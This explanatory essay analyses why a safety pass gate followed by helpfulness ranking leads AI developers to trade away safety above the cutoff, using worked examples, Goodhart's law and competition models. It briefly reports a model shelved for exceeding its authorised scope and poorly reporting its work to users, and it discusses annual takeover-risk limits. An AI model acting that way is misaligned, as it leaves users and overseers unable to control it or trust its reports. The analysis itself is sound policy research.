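# Why a safety pass gate followed by helpfulness ranking pushes AI models toward the safety margin

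## What a safety gate followed by a helpfulness ranking is

A safety gate followed by a helpfulness ranking is a two-step rule for choosing between AI models. The first step rejects every model whose score on a safety test falls below a fixed cutoff. The second step ranks the remaining models by helpfulness alone. Suppose a company sets the cutoff at 95% and tests two versions of a chatbot. Version A gives an acceptable answer to 98% of the questions on the safety test and version B to 95%, but users find B somewhat more helpful. The company ships B, because both versions pass and A's higher safety score doesn't count in the ranking.

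The company shipped the less safe model because it followed its rule. Nobody cheated, and the test may have been perfectly accurate. A developer who knows the rule beforehand can go further and ask, while A is still in training, how much more helpful it could become by giving up those three points. The rule doesn't penalize this trade as long as the score stays at 95% or above.

### The terms

Safety here means how reliably a model avoids harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for a crime or acting beyond its permissions. True safety is how safely the model behaves in use, and measured safety is its score on a particular test. Helpfulness is how useful the model is to the person who asked.

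*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, gives a concrete marking scheme for safety and helpfulness. A grading model gave each response a 1 for safety if it broke no rule in the relevant content policy, and a 0 if it broke one. It also rated helpfulness from 1 (no value to the user, such as a flat refusal) to 4 (a clear and complete answer). The paper averages helpfulness over the safe responses only, so safety acts as a simple gate that a response must pass before its helpfulness counts.

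The gate is the pass-or-fail step, and the cutoff is the lowest measured safety score that passes. Surplus safety is the amount by which a model's safety exceeds the cutoff. A has three points of surplus safety, and B has none.

The frontier is the most helpfulness a developer can reach at each level of safety with the methods it has. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes a user who asks how to create a strong chemical reaction at home. One possible answer names two household cleaning products that give off a toxic gas when mixed. Another tells the user not to try. A third suggests baking soda and vinegar, and a supervised laboratory for anything more advanced. The third answer is far more useful than the warning and about as safe, so a developer whose model gives the warning is not yet on the frontier and can gain helpfulness with almost no loss of safety. On the frontier,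 a developer can gain helpfulness only by giving up safety. If its model must pass a safety gate, the developer can give up surplus safety, the amount above what the gate requires, and still pass.

### What a gate can apply to

Developers and regulators apply gates to single responses, to a model's average on a test, and to the decision to release a model. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines the rule for a single response. The system draws N candidate answers to one prompt, discards those that a learned safety model scores below a threshold, and returns the remaining answer that a second learned model, the reward model, scores highest. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, applies a gate to an average by requiring at least 90% of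 a chatbot's sampled outputs to be free of 31 listed kinds of risk. OpenAI applied a gate to a release decision in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for reporting its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

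Passing at one level is weak evidence of passing at another. A model that scores 90% on average can still have all its failures in a single topic. A filter on single responses doesn't allow for a share of failures the way an average does, but it is only as accurate as the model doing the filtering.

Different parties can also carry out the two steps of the rule. In the sampling procedure that Wachi and colleagues describe, one piece of software both filters and ranks. Under the Chinese standard, a tester who follows the assessment methods in the appendix reaches a verdict of "compliant" or "non-compliant", with no grades above a pass. Customers do the ranking later, when they choose among the services that passed. A regulator's cutoff and customers' choices can therefore produce the full rule without anyone having written it down.

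This process can trade safety for helpfulness without anyone intending it. If the more helpful candidates tend to be riskier, the most helpful candidate that passes the gate will usually be near the cutoff.

### How it differs from adding the scores up

The obvious alternative is a weighted sum, which multiplies the safety score by a weight and adds the helpfulness score, so the version with the highest total wins. The table uses invented helpfulness scores out of 100 for A and B, adds a version C that is very helpful but fails the safety test, and counts each point of safety as two points of helpfulness.

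| Version | Safety (%) | Helpfulness | Gate at 95%, then helpfulness | Helpfulness + 2 × safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 70 | passes, ranks second | 266 |
| B | 95 | 74 | passes, wins | 264 |
| C | 90 | 90 | fails | 270, wins |

The weighted sum ranks A above B because surplus safety adds to the score. It also ranks C first, because C's helpfulness outweighs its safety failures. The gate excludes C, and the helpfulness ranking then puts B above A. Raising the weight on safety in the sum helps only up to a point. With a weight of 3, A wins, but a version of C with helpfulness of 95 would rank first again.

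In theory, a gate and a weighted sum are more similar than they appear. *Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026) treats the problem of picking the most useful option subject to a minimum expected level of safety, and notes that under standard mathematical conditions each minimum corresponds to some weight on safety. Varying the minimum then traces out the same frontier as varying the weight. If the two rules differed in no other way, choosing between them would only be a choice of notation.

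A cutoff isn't equivalent to a fixed weight, because the conditions can fail. In the table, no weight puts B first, because B needs a weight below about 1.3 to beat A and one above 3.2 to beat C. More importantly, the weight implied by a cutoff changes when the frontier moves. Suppose a better training method allows more safety and more helpfulness. With a fixed weight, the gain can be split between the two, depending on the shape of the new frontier. With a fixed cutoff, a developer who was already at 95% stays there and takes the entire gain as helpfulness.

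### Why people choose gates

Given all that, a gate may look like a poor choice. The case for it is actually quite strong.

The best argument is version C. Some failures are supposed to be unacceptable however helpful a response is, but a weighted sum always lets enough helpfulness make up for them. *Position* (2025), a paper on handling such requirements in deep learning, argues that a fixed weighted penalty is often the wrong default when a requirement is non-negotiable, and recommends training under explicit constraints instead. It acknowledges that constrained problems can be hard to solve, and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data. The shelved OpenAI model illustrates the principle. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests raise*, the model had become more capable at complex tasks but worse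 at staying within the limits that users set, and OpenAI did not release it despite the added capability.

Gates are also easy to state. A regulator can write "not less than 90 percent" into a standard, and a tester can check it with a thousand questions. Combining safety and helpfulness into one score would mean publishing how much helpfulness makes up for giving instructions for making poison gas, which would start an argument that no regulator wants. Engineers have also long worked this way. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018), a guide for practitioners, has a chapter on "optimizing and satisficing metrics", in which a satisficing metric only has to be good enough. In the usual example, an image classifier has to answer within 100 milliseconds, and the most accurate classifier that does so is chosen.

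The habit suits safety less well than speed. Users cannot tell 50 milliseconds from 90, so giving up surplus speed does not hurt them. But a model that gives harmful answers to 5% of test questions is less safe than one that gives them to 2%, provided the test is valid.

The remaining argument concerns chatbots that refuse every request. Such a chatbot is perfectly safe by most tests but useless, as Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Safe RLHF*, which presents a training method that maximises helpfulness under a limit on harm. It can win if developers maximise safety or weight it heavily enough. A gate alone would also pass it, but a helpfulness ranking after the gate puts it last. The Standardization Administration of China evidently saw the problem, because the reference methods in its standard set two gates. A model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse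 and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer, so it can also fail by declining harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

A related claim is that exceeding a safety threshold may add little true safety. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports a small experiment in which one model generated 20 responses to each prompt and Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that rates the safety of text, scored them. The share of safe responses rose steeply as scores approached the threshold and then levelled off at about 90%, so about one in ten passing responses was still unsafe. The paper therefore aims only to reach the threshold, because maximising the score could make answers overly conservative. If this pattern held generally, developers who gave up surplus measured safety would lose very little true safety. But the result comes from one generator and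 one scorer, and scores on single responses may behave quite differently from a model's pass rate on a test.

### The prediction

Drift to the margin is the predicted fall of surplus safety toward zero as developers trade it for helpfulness. The prediction applies only to binding gates, meaning gates whose removal would lead the developer to choose a less safe model. If lawyers and customers already hold a company to 99%, a 95% cutoff isn't binding, and a model well above it doesn't contradict the prediction.

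It would count against the prediction if many developers cleared the same binding gate by the same wide distance in successive releases, despite knowing how to turn some of that distance into helpfulness. A smooth spread of scores across the cutoff would also count against it, because developers who aim for the cutoff should produce bunching, an excess of cases just on the passing side.

Developers often deliberately make a model safer than the gate requires, so that a noisy test doesn't fail their model by bad luck. This surplus should shrink as the test becomes more precise, so any that remains after the noise is gone needs another explanation.

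A fall in safety alone does not confirm the prediction either, because carelessness or a change in training data can also lower safety. If models are drifting to the margin, the fall should stop near the cutoff. The strongest evidence would come from changing the cutoff. If a regulator raised it from 95% to 97%, measured safety should rise to about 97% and stay there, and if the regulator lowered it again, safety should fall with it.

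### Goodhart's law

This drift toward the safety margin differs from Goodhart's law, which *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes in its popular wording as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart's original claim, made in 1975 about British monetary policy, was narrower: a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the idea into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms. Its basic model is itself a gate, in which a regulator admits every state whose measured value reaches a threshold. The regressional and adversarial forms matter most for safety tests. In the regressional form, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for errors that raise the score, so what passes is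 worse than its score, by an amount that depends on how the errors are distributed. In the adversarial form, the measure loses its meaning because those being measured act on it to serve their own aims. In both forms, measured safety diverges from true safety. Drift to the margin can happen without that divergence, since version B may be exactly as safe as its score. The effects can still compound, because a model with no surplus above the threshold is actually below it if the test overstates its safety.

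### What could settle the question

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether the drift happens. Formal argument can show that trading away surplus safety is advantageous under stated assumptions, but not that any company meets those assumptions. Training experiments with a safety threshold are more direct, because researchers can measure where safety settles while an algorithm optimizes for helpfulness, but the algorithm doesn't have a reputation to protect or lawyers to consult, as a company does. Firms and schools have both, and their responses to pass marks are documented in some detail, but they may not resemble AI developers. The records of released models concern AI developers directly but are the hardest to interpret, because a published safety score shows how the released model performed, not what else its developer could have released.

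## Why surplus safety is traded away when the test is exact

Assume for now that the safety test is exact, so measured safety equals true safety. Let s be a model's safety, τ (tau) the cutoff, and h(s) the helpfulness on the frontier at safety s. A developer who wants to rank as high as possible chooses s to maximise h(s), subject to s ≥ τ.

### The derivation

Suppose helpfulness falls as safety rises, at the cutoff τ and everywhere above it. Then for any safety level above τ, a slightly lower level still passes and gives more helpfulness, so no level above τ is the best one. Levels below τ fail the gate. The best level is therefore s = τ, where surplus safety is zero.

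Suppose a hypothetical frontier is h(s) = 80 − 0.2(s − 90)², where h is helpfulness and s is safety in percent, and the cutoff is 95%. Helpfulness peaks at 80 when safety is 90%. Below that level, the model is so careless that its own users suffer, and above it, the model starts to refuse or water down things that users wanted. A developer who trained a model to 98% safety before the gate existed has a helpfulness score of 67.2. Lowering safety to 97% would raise the score to 70.2, 96% would raise it to 72.8, and 95% would raise it to 75. The gains shrink with each step (3.0, then 2.6, then 2.2) but remain positive, so the developer goes all the way to 95%. The developer would go further, since 94% safety would give 76.8, but that model would fail the gate.

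For a developer to choose the cutoff, helpfulness must be lower everywhere above it, not just immediately above it. If helpfulness dipped just above the cutoff and then climbed to a second, higher peak at 99%, a developer who looked past the dip would choose 99%. When the frontier has a single peak, as in the example, a fall at the cutoff is enough, because helpfulness keeps falling from there.

### The shadow price of the gate

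The shadow price of the gate is the helpfulness a developer gains per point by which the cutoff falls. The standard way to find it is to add the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ (lambda), which cannot be negative, and to look for the best s in

h(s) + λ(s − τ).

At the best choice, h′(s) + λ = 0 and λ(s − τ) = 0, where h′(s) is the slope of the frontier. The second condition means that either the developer chooses a safety level exactly at the cutoff, s = τ, or the multiplier λ is zero. *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality*, a text on optimisation, gives the general rule that a constraint has a multiplier of zero when it doesn't hold with equality.

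In the example, the slope is −0.4(s − 90), which is −2 at the cutoff, so the shadow price is 2. This rate holds only at the cutoff because the frontier flattens at lower safety scores. Lowering the cutoff by a tenth of a point gains 0.198 points of helpfulness, and lowering it by a full point gains 1.8 rather than 2.

With a cutoff of 88%, the developer would choose 90%, where helpfulness peaks. Moving the cutoff to 87% or 89% wouldn't change that choice, so the gate doesn't bind and its shadow price is zero. The model would have two points of surplus safety, but no rule or competitor would lead the developer to give them up, because doing so would make the model less helpful as well as less safe.

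The shadow price is also the weight on safety at which maximising a weighted sum gives the same result as the gate. A developer who maximises h + 2s chooses the point where the slope of h is −2, which is again 95%.

### Attributes left out of an objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a similar but more general result. They model a robot that changes the world on behalf of a human who cares about several attributes of it, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a lower bound. If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lower bound. The proof follows the same steps as the derivation above. If a missing attribute were still above its bound, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the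 objective, and score higher.

They don't discuss pass marks, and their lower bounds are features of the world, whereas a gate creates a lower bound where none existed. It protects safety up to the cutoff, but any safety beyond that is missing from the objective in their sense.

Their example is a system that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the system maximises only the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the other two fall to zero, and the total is 14.1. Adding a floor of 4 under diversity and well-being raises the total to 19.7, with diversity and well-being both at exactly 4.

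So a floor can do most of the good that a complete objective would do, even though it leaves no surplus. How much good it does depends on its height, so drift to the margin is much less worrying when the floor is set at the right level. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem covers very low floors. If, roughly, gains in other attributes can't make up for unlimited losses in one, then a low enough floor lets the robot push total value below any given level.

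### Gates on an average

Many gates apply to an average over different kinds of harm, which makes the trade worse. Suppose a safety test covers ten categories of harm with the same number of questions in each. A model that scores 98% in nine categories and 68% in the tenth averages 95% and passes. If the tenth category is biological weapons, few people would call this model safe.

A developer can arrive at this pattern just by trying to pass with the least loss of helpfulness. Suppose each point of safety lowers helpfulness by 0.1 points in each of nine categories and by 0.5 points in the tenth, perhaps because harmful and harmless questions in the tenth look so alike that a cautious model refuses both. The developer starts from 95% safety in every category. Raising nine categories by three points each loses 2.7 points of helpfulness, and lowering the tenth by 27 points gains 13.5. Average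 safety stays the same, and the model is 10.8 points more helpful. At these constant rates, the developer would gain more by going further, to 100% in nine categories and 50% in the tenth. In practice, each added point of safety would probably lower helpfulness by more than the one before, and the developer would stop once the last point lowered it by the same amount in every category.

Safety therefore ends up lowest where it reduces helpfulness most. The severity of the harm doesn't affect this, because the average counts an unsafe answer about nerve agents and a rude joke as one failure each.

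Under the Chinese standard's 90% requirement alone, a chatbot could fail every question about three of the standard's 31 kinds of risk and still pass with 90.3%, if testers spread their questions evenly across all 31.

A regulator can set a separate cutoff for each category. That rules out the 68% score, but it creates ten surpluses to trade away instead of one, and the nine strong categories can now fall from 98% to 95%. The same problem can also occur within a category, because a score for dangerous chemistry is itself an average over chemicals.

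### What happens when safety methods improve

Suppose researchers find a training method that sacrifices less helpfulness for added safety, so that the frontier becomes h(s) = 80 − 0.1(s − 90)². Helpfulness still peaks at 80, but it now falls half as fast as before when safety rises above 90.

| | Gate at 95%, then helpfulness | Highest h + 2s |
|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | safety 95, helpfulness 75 | safety 95, helpfulness 75 |
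| After the improvement | safety 95, helpfulness 77.5 | safety 100, helpfulness 70 |

Both rules led to 95% safety before the improvement. After it, safety stays at 95% under the gate, but the developer raises it to 100% under the weighted score. The developer even gives up some helpfulness to do this, because each point of safety now requires a smaller loss of helpfulness.

Probably the most important consequence of the derivation is that, when the gate binds, better safety methods make models more helpful but no safer. Researchers could spend years reducing how much helpfulness a model gives up to be safe, and the public would still get models with exactly the same rate of harmful answers.

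How the gate compares with a score depends on the kind of progress. A method that adds five points of helpfulness at every level of safety doesn't change the slope of the frontier, so under both rules safety stays at 95% and helpfulness rises by five points. If a method moves the original frontier two points towards safety, so that helpfulness peaks at 92% safety, the gate yields 95% safety and 78.2 helpfulness, while the score yields 97% and 75. If progress moves the peak past the cutoff, to 96% safety, the gate no longer affects the choice. The developer then chooses 96% because that model is the most helpful, and further progress of this kind raises safety even without a rule.

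Robert Trager and colleagues' safety-performance tradeoff model of competition between AI developers raises a similar worry without any gate. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* introduces an interactive version of the model. It describes a scenario in which researchers discover a cheap way to align many AI systems and every company learns it, yet some years later the deployed systems are as risky as before. The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Companies use the breakthrough to improve performance and beat their rivals, and this competition can erode the entire safety gain.

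The model has an exception for companies that already operate where extra performance is prohibitively expensive. Taking more risk would gain them nothing, so a safety breakthrough reduces their risk. Adding a gate stops safety from falling below the cutoff, however fierce the competition, but a developer at the cutoff uses the breakthrough to increase helpfulness even without a rival.

### Why a buyer does better with a score

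In the example, a regulator who knew the new frontier could make the two rules agree again by moving the cutoff to 100%. Choosing a cutoff is harder when developers have different frontiers that only they know. Economists have studied this problem in procurement, where a buyer wants low prices and high quality but doesn't know the suppliers' costs.

*Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) compares two ways of buying. In a price-only auction with minimum standards, the buyer publishes a minimum for each aspect of quality and picks the cheapest offer that meets them all. In a scoring auction, the buyer publishes a formula that combines price and quality and picks the offer with the highest score. Asker and Cantillon prove that a buyer is always better off with the scoring auction if the formula matches how much the buyer values quality.

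The proof starts with every supplier offering exactly the minimum quality, because extra quality costs money and wins nothing. Write v(Q) for the buyer's value of quality Q and c(Q) for a supplier's cost. With a minimum of Q̄, a supplier can create a net value of v(Q̄) − c(Q̄). Under the score, the supplier picks the quality that maximizes v(Q) − c(Q), so the net value is at least as large. Under either rule, competition gives the buyer, on average, the net value that the second-best supplier could have created. That value is also at least as large under the score, so the buyer gets at least as much on average.

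The minimum would do equally well only if it happened to equal the ideal quality for whichever supplier came second. The two frontiers above show the loss when it doesn't. Suppose one developer uses the old method, another uses the new one, and the customer values a point of safety at two points of helpfulness. For the developer with the old method, 95% safety is ideal, so the gate causes no loss. The developer with the new method offers the customer a combined value of 267.5 under the gate and 270 under the score.

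Two of the theorem's conditions are hard to meet for AI. First, Asker and Cantillon assume that the buyer can write quality into a contract, and they warn that a contract that covers only some aspects of quality can create perverse incentives. Second, the buyer must know its own preferences well enough to publish them, which a regulator using a gate doesn't have to do.

### A pass mark can still raise average quality

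Pass marks aren't always a mistake, though the auction result makes them look like one. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao, 2026) models an agent, such as a student or a manufacturer, who has a private ability θ and chooses a quality q at a cost of c(q)/θ, so quality costs less for abler agents. Employers or customers see only a rating and pay an amount equal to the quality they expect given that rating. Under a pass/fail test with a pass mark of q₀, agents whose ability is below c(q₀)/q₀ choose zero quality, and everyone else chooses exactly q₀, with no surplus.

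Such a test can still produce the highest possible average quality. Xiao proves this for populations in which higher levels of ability are more common than lower ones. Suppose abilities run from just above 0 to 1, the share of agents at each level is proportional to that level, and the cost is q²/2, as in one of Xiao's examples. If buyers could see quality directly, each agent would choose a quality equal to its ability, and the average would be about 0.67. The pass mark that maximizes average quality is about 1.15. A third of the agents then fail and produce nothing, but the rest produce 1.15, more than even the ablest agent would choose if buyers could see quality, and the average rises to about 0.77. The abler agents work harder because they want to distinguish themselves from those who fail.

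When low-ability agents are the majority, the loss from excluding them is too great. In Xiao's example of such a population, the best rule is to set a minimum that everyone can reach and publish the exact quality above it. Agents then have a reason to exceed the minimum, because buyers pay for quality they can see.

Unlike AI developers, Xiao's agents have only one attribute to offer, quality, which is both what the test measures and what buyers pay for. They stop at the pass mark because more quality takes effort and nobody would notice it. After a safety gate, customers rank the AI models that passed by helpfulness, which developers can increase by reducing safety. Xiao's result therefore shows that scores can cluster at the pass mark under a good rule, but not that a gate followed by a helpfulness ranking is a good rule.

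### What the result assumes

The derivation rests on several assumptions, and a developer can keep surplus safety, or even gain some, when one of them fails.

The derivation applies only if more safety means less helpfulness at the cutoff. If helpfulness is still rising with safety there, the developer goes beyond the cutoff to reach peak helpfulness. If the frontier is flat there, surplus safety doesn't reduce helpfulness, and the derivation doesn't determine where the developer settles.

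The developer must also be able to move along the frontier, but adjusting a trained model's safety score by exactly half a point may be impossible or expensive. A developer whose only candidates score 98%, 96.5% and 93% on safety will release the one at 96.5%, which has a helpfulness of about 71.6. Lowering safety to 95% would add about 3.4 points of helpfulness, but if another round of training costs more than that gain is worth, the safety surplus of 1.5 points remains.

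Rewards from outside the ranking, such as a better reputation or a lower risk of lawsuits, produce surplus safety only if they exceed the shadow price, which is the helpfulness lost for each extra point of safety. In the example, the shadow price at 95% is two points of helpfulness. A reward worth one point of helpfulness per point of safety therefore leaves the developer at 95%, while a reward worth three moves it to 97.5%. Small rewards can have no visible effect for a long time and then start to work, because better safety methods lower the shadow price. When the improvement in the example cuts it from 2 to 1, a reward of 1.5 that previously had no effect moves the developer to 97.5%. This is the main exception to the claim that a binding gate turns safety progress into helpfulness.

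For developers to trade away all surplus safety, the cutoff has to be known and fixed. If a developer learns only after training whether it is 94% or 96%, and failing has serious consequences, the sensible choice is to aim for 96%. Half the time, the cutoff will turn out to be 94%, leaving two points of surplus. Xiao mentions exams with a random pass mark that students don't know in advance, and shows that randomness in ratings can raise average quality when middling ability is scarce. If developers instead expect the regulator to raise the cutoff whenever models pass easily, they have another reason to avoid surplus safety.

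A developer trades away surplus safety only if it starts above the line. One that would otherwise choose 92% safety, with helpfulness of 79.2, must raise safety to 95% and lose 4.2 points of helpfulness, so the gate makes its model safer. Across an industry, a new gate lowers safety for some developers and raises it for others, so average safety can rise or fall while the spread narrows. Some developers may also give up, as Xiao's weaker agents do, and stay out of the market that the gate covers.

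Finally, the derivation treats the developer as a single decision-maker. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a generalist who builds a base model and a specialist who adapts it to a use such as medical screening, with the two sharing the revenue. They find that setting a weak safety minimum only for the specialist can make the final product less safe than setting no minimum at all.

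In an example using the simplest version of the model, each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 4, split equally between the two companies, and adding x units of safety costs a company x². Without regulation, each company adds one unit, so the product has a safety of 2. The generalist receives 4 in revenue and spends 1, for a profit of 3. If a regulator requires the specialist to deliver safety of at least 1.8, the generalist adds nothing, because the specialist must reach 1.8 whatever it receives. The generalist's profit rises to 3.6. The specialist adds all 1.8 units at a cost of 3.24 and still makes a profit of 0.36. Safety falls from 2 to the required minimum of 1.8.

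The product already exceeded this minimum before anyone imposed it, so the usual test of whether a gate is binding would not have detected the danger. Setting minimums for both companies can prevent the effect. Laufer and colleagues show that well-chosen minimums can even raise safety and performance together, because each company can then rely on the other to do its share.

### Competition for rank

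Some developers value surplus safety for its own sake. Competition makes it harder for them to keep it, although the derivation so far suggests that they will. Without competition, a developer who regards each point of safety as worth three points of helpfulness chooses 97.5% safety and helpfulness of 68.75, for a total value of 361.25 by its own standard. A rival who cares only about rank chooses 95% safety and helpfulness of 75, and ranks first.

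The careful developer can match the rival by moving to 95%, which it values at 360, only 1.25 points less than its current position. If matching the rival gives it an even chance of first place, it will give up its entire surplus when first place is worth more than 2.5 points. A developer who values safety at four points would not make the move unless first place was worth more than 10 points. Sincere concern for safety therefore makes a developer more resistant, but first place could easily be worth more than 10 points in a market where the top-ranked model wins most of the customers.

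The number of competitors also matters. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In the model, as more firms join the race, a larger share of the industry's resources goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

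Their model contains no gate, so it shows the direction of the pressure but not where it would stop. With a gate, the pressure stops at the cutoff, so careful developers have a reason to want a higher cutoff. If a regulator raised it to 97.5%, the careful developer could have the safety it prefers without losing its rank, because its rival would have to meet the same cutoff. Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that real companies may support regulation because common rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up.

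### If the cutoff is right, is surplus worth anything?

A regulator might see no problem with this. If 95% is the right cutoff, a model at 95% is safe enough, and everyone benefits from any helpfulness gained by giving up the surplus.

If a point of safety really is worth two points of helpfulness, trading away the surplus is correct, because the model at 95% has a combined value of 265 and the model at 98% has 263.2. The case is even clearer when danger begins at a sharp line. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research, rises at a steady rate. There is no risk of disaster as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. In the most restrained equilibrium in the paper, two tied firms race up to the threshold and then advance exactly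 along it. They lose nothing by keeping no surplus, because the paper assumes zero risk at the threshold.

Nobody knows where such a line lies for a real model. Suppose that a disaster as bad as losing 18 points of helpfulness happens if safety is below some critical level, and that this level is equally likely to be anywhere between 92% and 98%. If a regulator sets the cutoff at the best guess, 95%, there is an even chance that the critical level is higher. Each further point of safety rules out another sixth of the range, which is worth 3 points of helpfulness. At the cutoff, gaining that point sacrifices only 2 points of helpfulness, so some surplus is worth having. The best level is 97.5%.

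This reply supports a higher cutoff, but once the regulator has raised it to 97.5%, the original objection applies again. Not every kind of uncertainty favours more safety, either. If the regulator is unsure whether a point of safety is worth one point of helpfulness or three, and considers both equally likely, the average is two and 95% remains the best level.

The stronger reply is that no fixed cutoff stays right. In the example, the improved training method moved the best level of safety from 95% to 100% for someone who values it at two points. A regulator would have to notice the new method, work out the new frontier and revise the rule. Until then, every developer at the cutoff would be less safe than it should be. A single cutoff also can't suit every developer, because the right level for one with good safety methods is too strict for one without them.

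### Developers who aim to satisfy someone else

The derivation also assumes that whoever sets the gate and the developer mean the same thing by safety. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, explains that this kind of reasoning about trade-offs applies when a developer chooses the precautions that reduce risk the most for each unit of usefulness lost. A developer who shares the author's concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is close behind, would do this. So would a developer who doesn't share them but lets worried employees choose the precautions, up to a fixed loss of usefulness.

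This argument doesn't apply when a developer acts to satisfy regulators, the public or staff who disagree with it about what is dangerous. The developer then chooses the precautions that please those people most for each unit of usefulness lost, and these may do little for safety.

A gate with an exact test leads to efficient trade-offs, but these can still move a model toward the safety margin. The post gives the example of a rule that forbids a company from imposing more than a certain percentage risk of an AI takeover each year. A company under this rule would look for the cheapest way to reduce its risk to the permitted percentage, and would stop there. The post argues that if extra capability brings diminishing returns, a developer who shares the author's concerns will spend more on safety as it becomes more capable. A developer who cares only about passing the gate has no reason to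 do so.

The author doubts that such a rule will work in practice. He expects AI companies to impose takeover risks of roughly 10% or 20% a year, which he thinks potential regulators would find insane. So if a regulator set a limit and companies reported meeting it, he would suspect the risk assessment rather than the limit. He offers no data for this forecast, but if he is right, the assumption that the test is exact matters more than objections about where the cutoff should lie.

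Without an exact test, the developer trades helpfulness against the safety that the assessor can measure, rather than true safety. Suppose two precautions each reduce helpfulness by one point. One adds two points of true safety that the assessor can't measure, and the other adds one point to the safety score. A developer who needs one more point to pass will choose the second.

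## Noisy safety tests and regressional Goodhart

No real safety test is exact. A test with 1,000 questions samples only a few of the requests that users will make, so a model that responds safely to 95% of all requests may score 94% on one set of questions and 96% on another. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. Because of this noise, some models that are less safe than the cutoff pass. Developers also have a reason to keep their models somewhat safer than the cutoff, because a model exactly at the cutoff fails about half the time.

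### What passes a noisy gate

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of a gate, the measure M is the goal G plus random noise. Here G is an AI model's true safety and M is its measured safety. Suppose true safety across many AI models is normally distributed with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 1 point, the test error has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, and the cutoff is 95%.

Half of the models pass. Their measured safety averages 95.97%, but their true safety averages only 95.65%. The gap arises because models near the average are more common than very safe ones. A score of 97% could come from a model at 96.3% with a lucky set of questions or from one at 97.7% with an unlucky set, and there are about 16 times as many models at 96.3%. A model that scores M has an expected true safety of 95 + (M − 95)/1.49, so on average about a third of any measured surplus over 95% is luck.

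About 19% of the models that pass are truly below 95%. They aren't far below it, with an average of 94.6%.

A higher cutoff makes the gap wider. With a cutoff of 97%, only 5% of models pass. They average 97.5% on the test, but their true average is 96.7%, so the typical model that passes is truly below the cutoff. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It isn't very harmful by itself, though, because the models that pass at 97% are still safer than those that pass at 95%.

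A second test could distinguish this effect from drift to the margin. If testers gave a new set of questions to the models that passed the 95% threshold, the models' average score would fall from 95.97% to 95.65% under regressional Goodhart. Models whose developers had traded away all their surplus under an exact test would score 95% both times.

### What the helpfulness ranking adds

The 19% figure describes a typical model that passes, but customers choose the most helpful one that passes, and on the frontier more helpful models are less safe.

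Suppose ten developers each have a model drawn at random from the same population, and all ten models are on the frontier. Any model truly below 95% is then more helpful than any model above 95%, so the winner is truly below 95% whenever at least one model below 95% passes the test. That happens about 64% of the time.

The same pattern shows up with just three models. Their helpfulness scores come from the frontier in the earlier example, h(s) = 80 − 0.2(s − 90)², rounded to whole points.

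| True safety (%) | Helpfulness | Chance of passing | Chance of ranking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94.5 | 76 | 24% | 24% |
| 95.5 | 74 | 76% | 58% |
| 97 | 70 | over 99% | 18% |

The model at 94.5% fails the safety test most of the time, but it ranks first whenever it passes. If ten developers submit models at 94.5% instead of one, there is about a 93% chance that at least one passes, and the winner's true safety is then below the threshold.

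This can happen without anyone cheating. The ten developers may sincerely believe that their models are at 95%, and the tester may do everything right. The test is as accurate for each model as it was before, but the ranking selects the model that benefited most from the test's errors.

Developers who know this have a reason to join the ten rivals at 94.5%. A developer at 95.5% wins only if its own model passes and all ten rivals fail, which happens about 5% of the time. If it moves to 94.5% as well, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the eleven models passes. That chance is split equally among the eleven developers, so its own chance of winning rises to 8.6%.

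These results depend on a negative relationship between safety and helpfulness. If some developers have much better methods than others, the most helpful models may also be the safest. The ranking would then tend to remove the models that passed by luck.

### The buffer

Gambling makes sense for the developers at 94.5% only if failing the test doesn't hurt them much. Failing could be very expensive for a company that has spent a year on a model and promised it to customers, so such a company keeps a buffer, much as some factories with variable emissions keep their average well below the legal limit.

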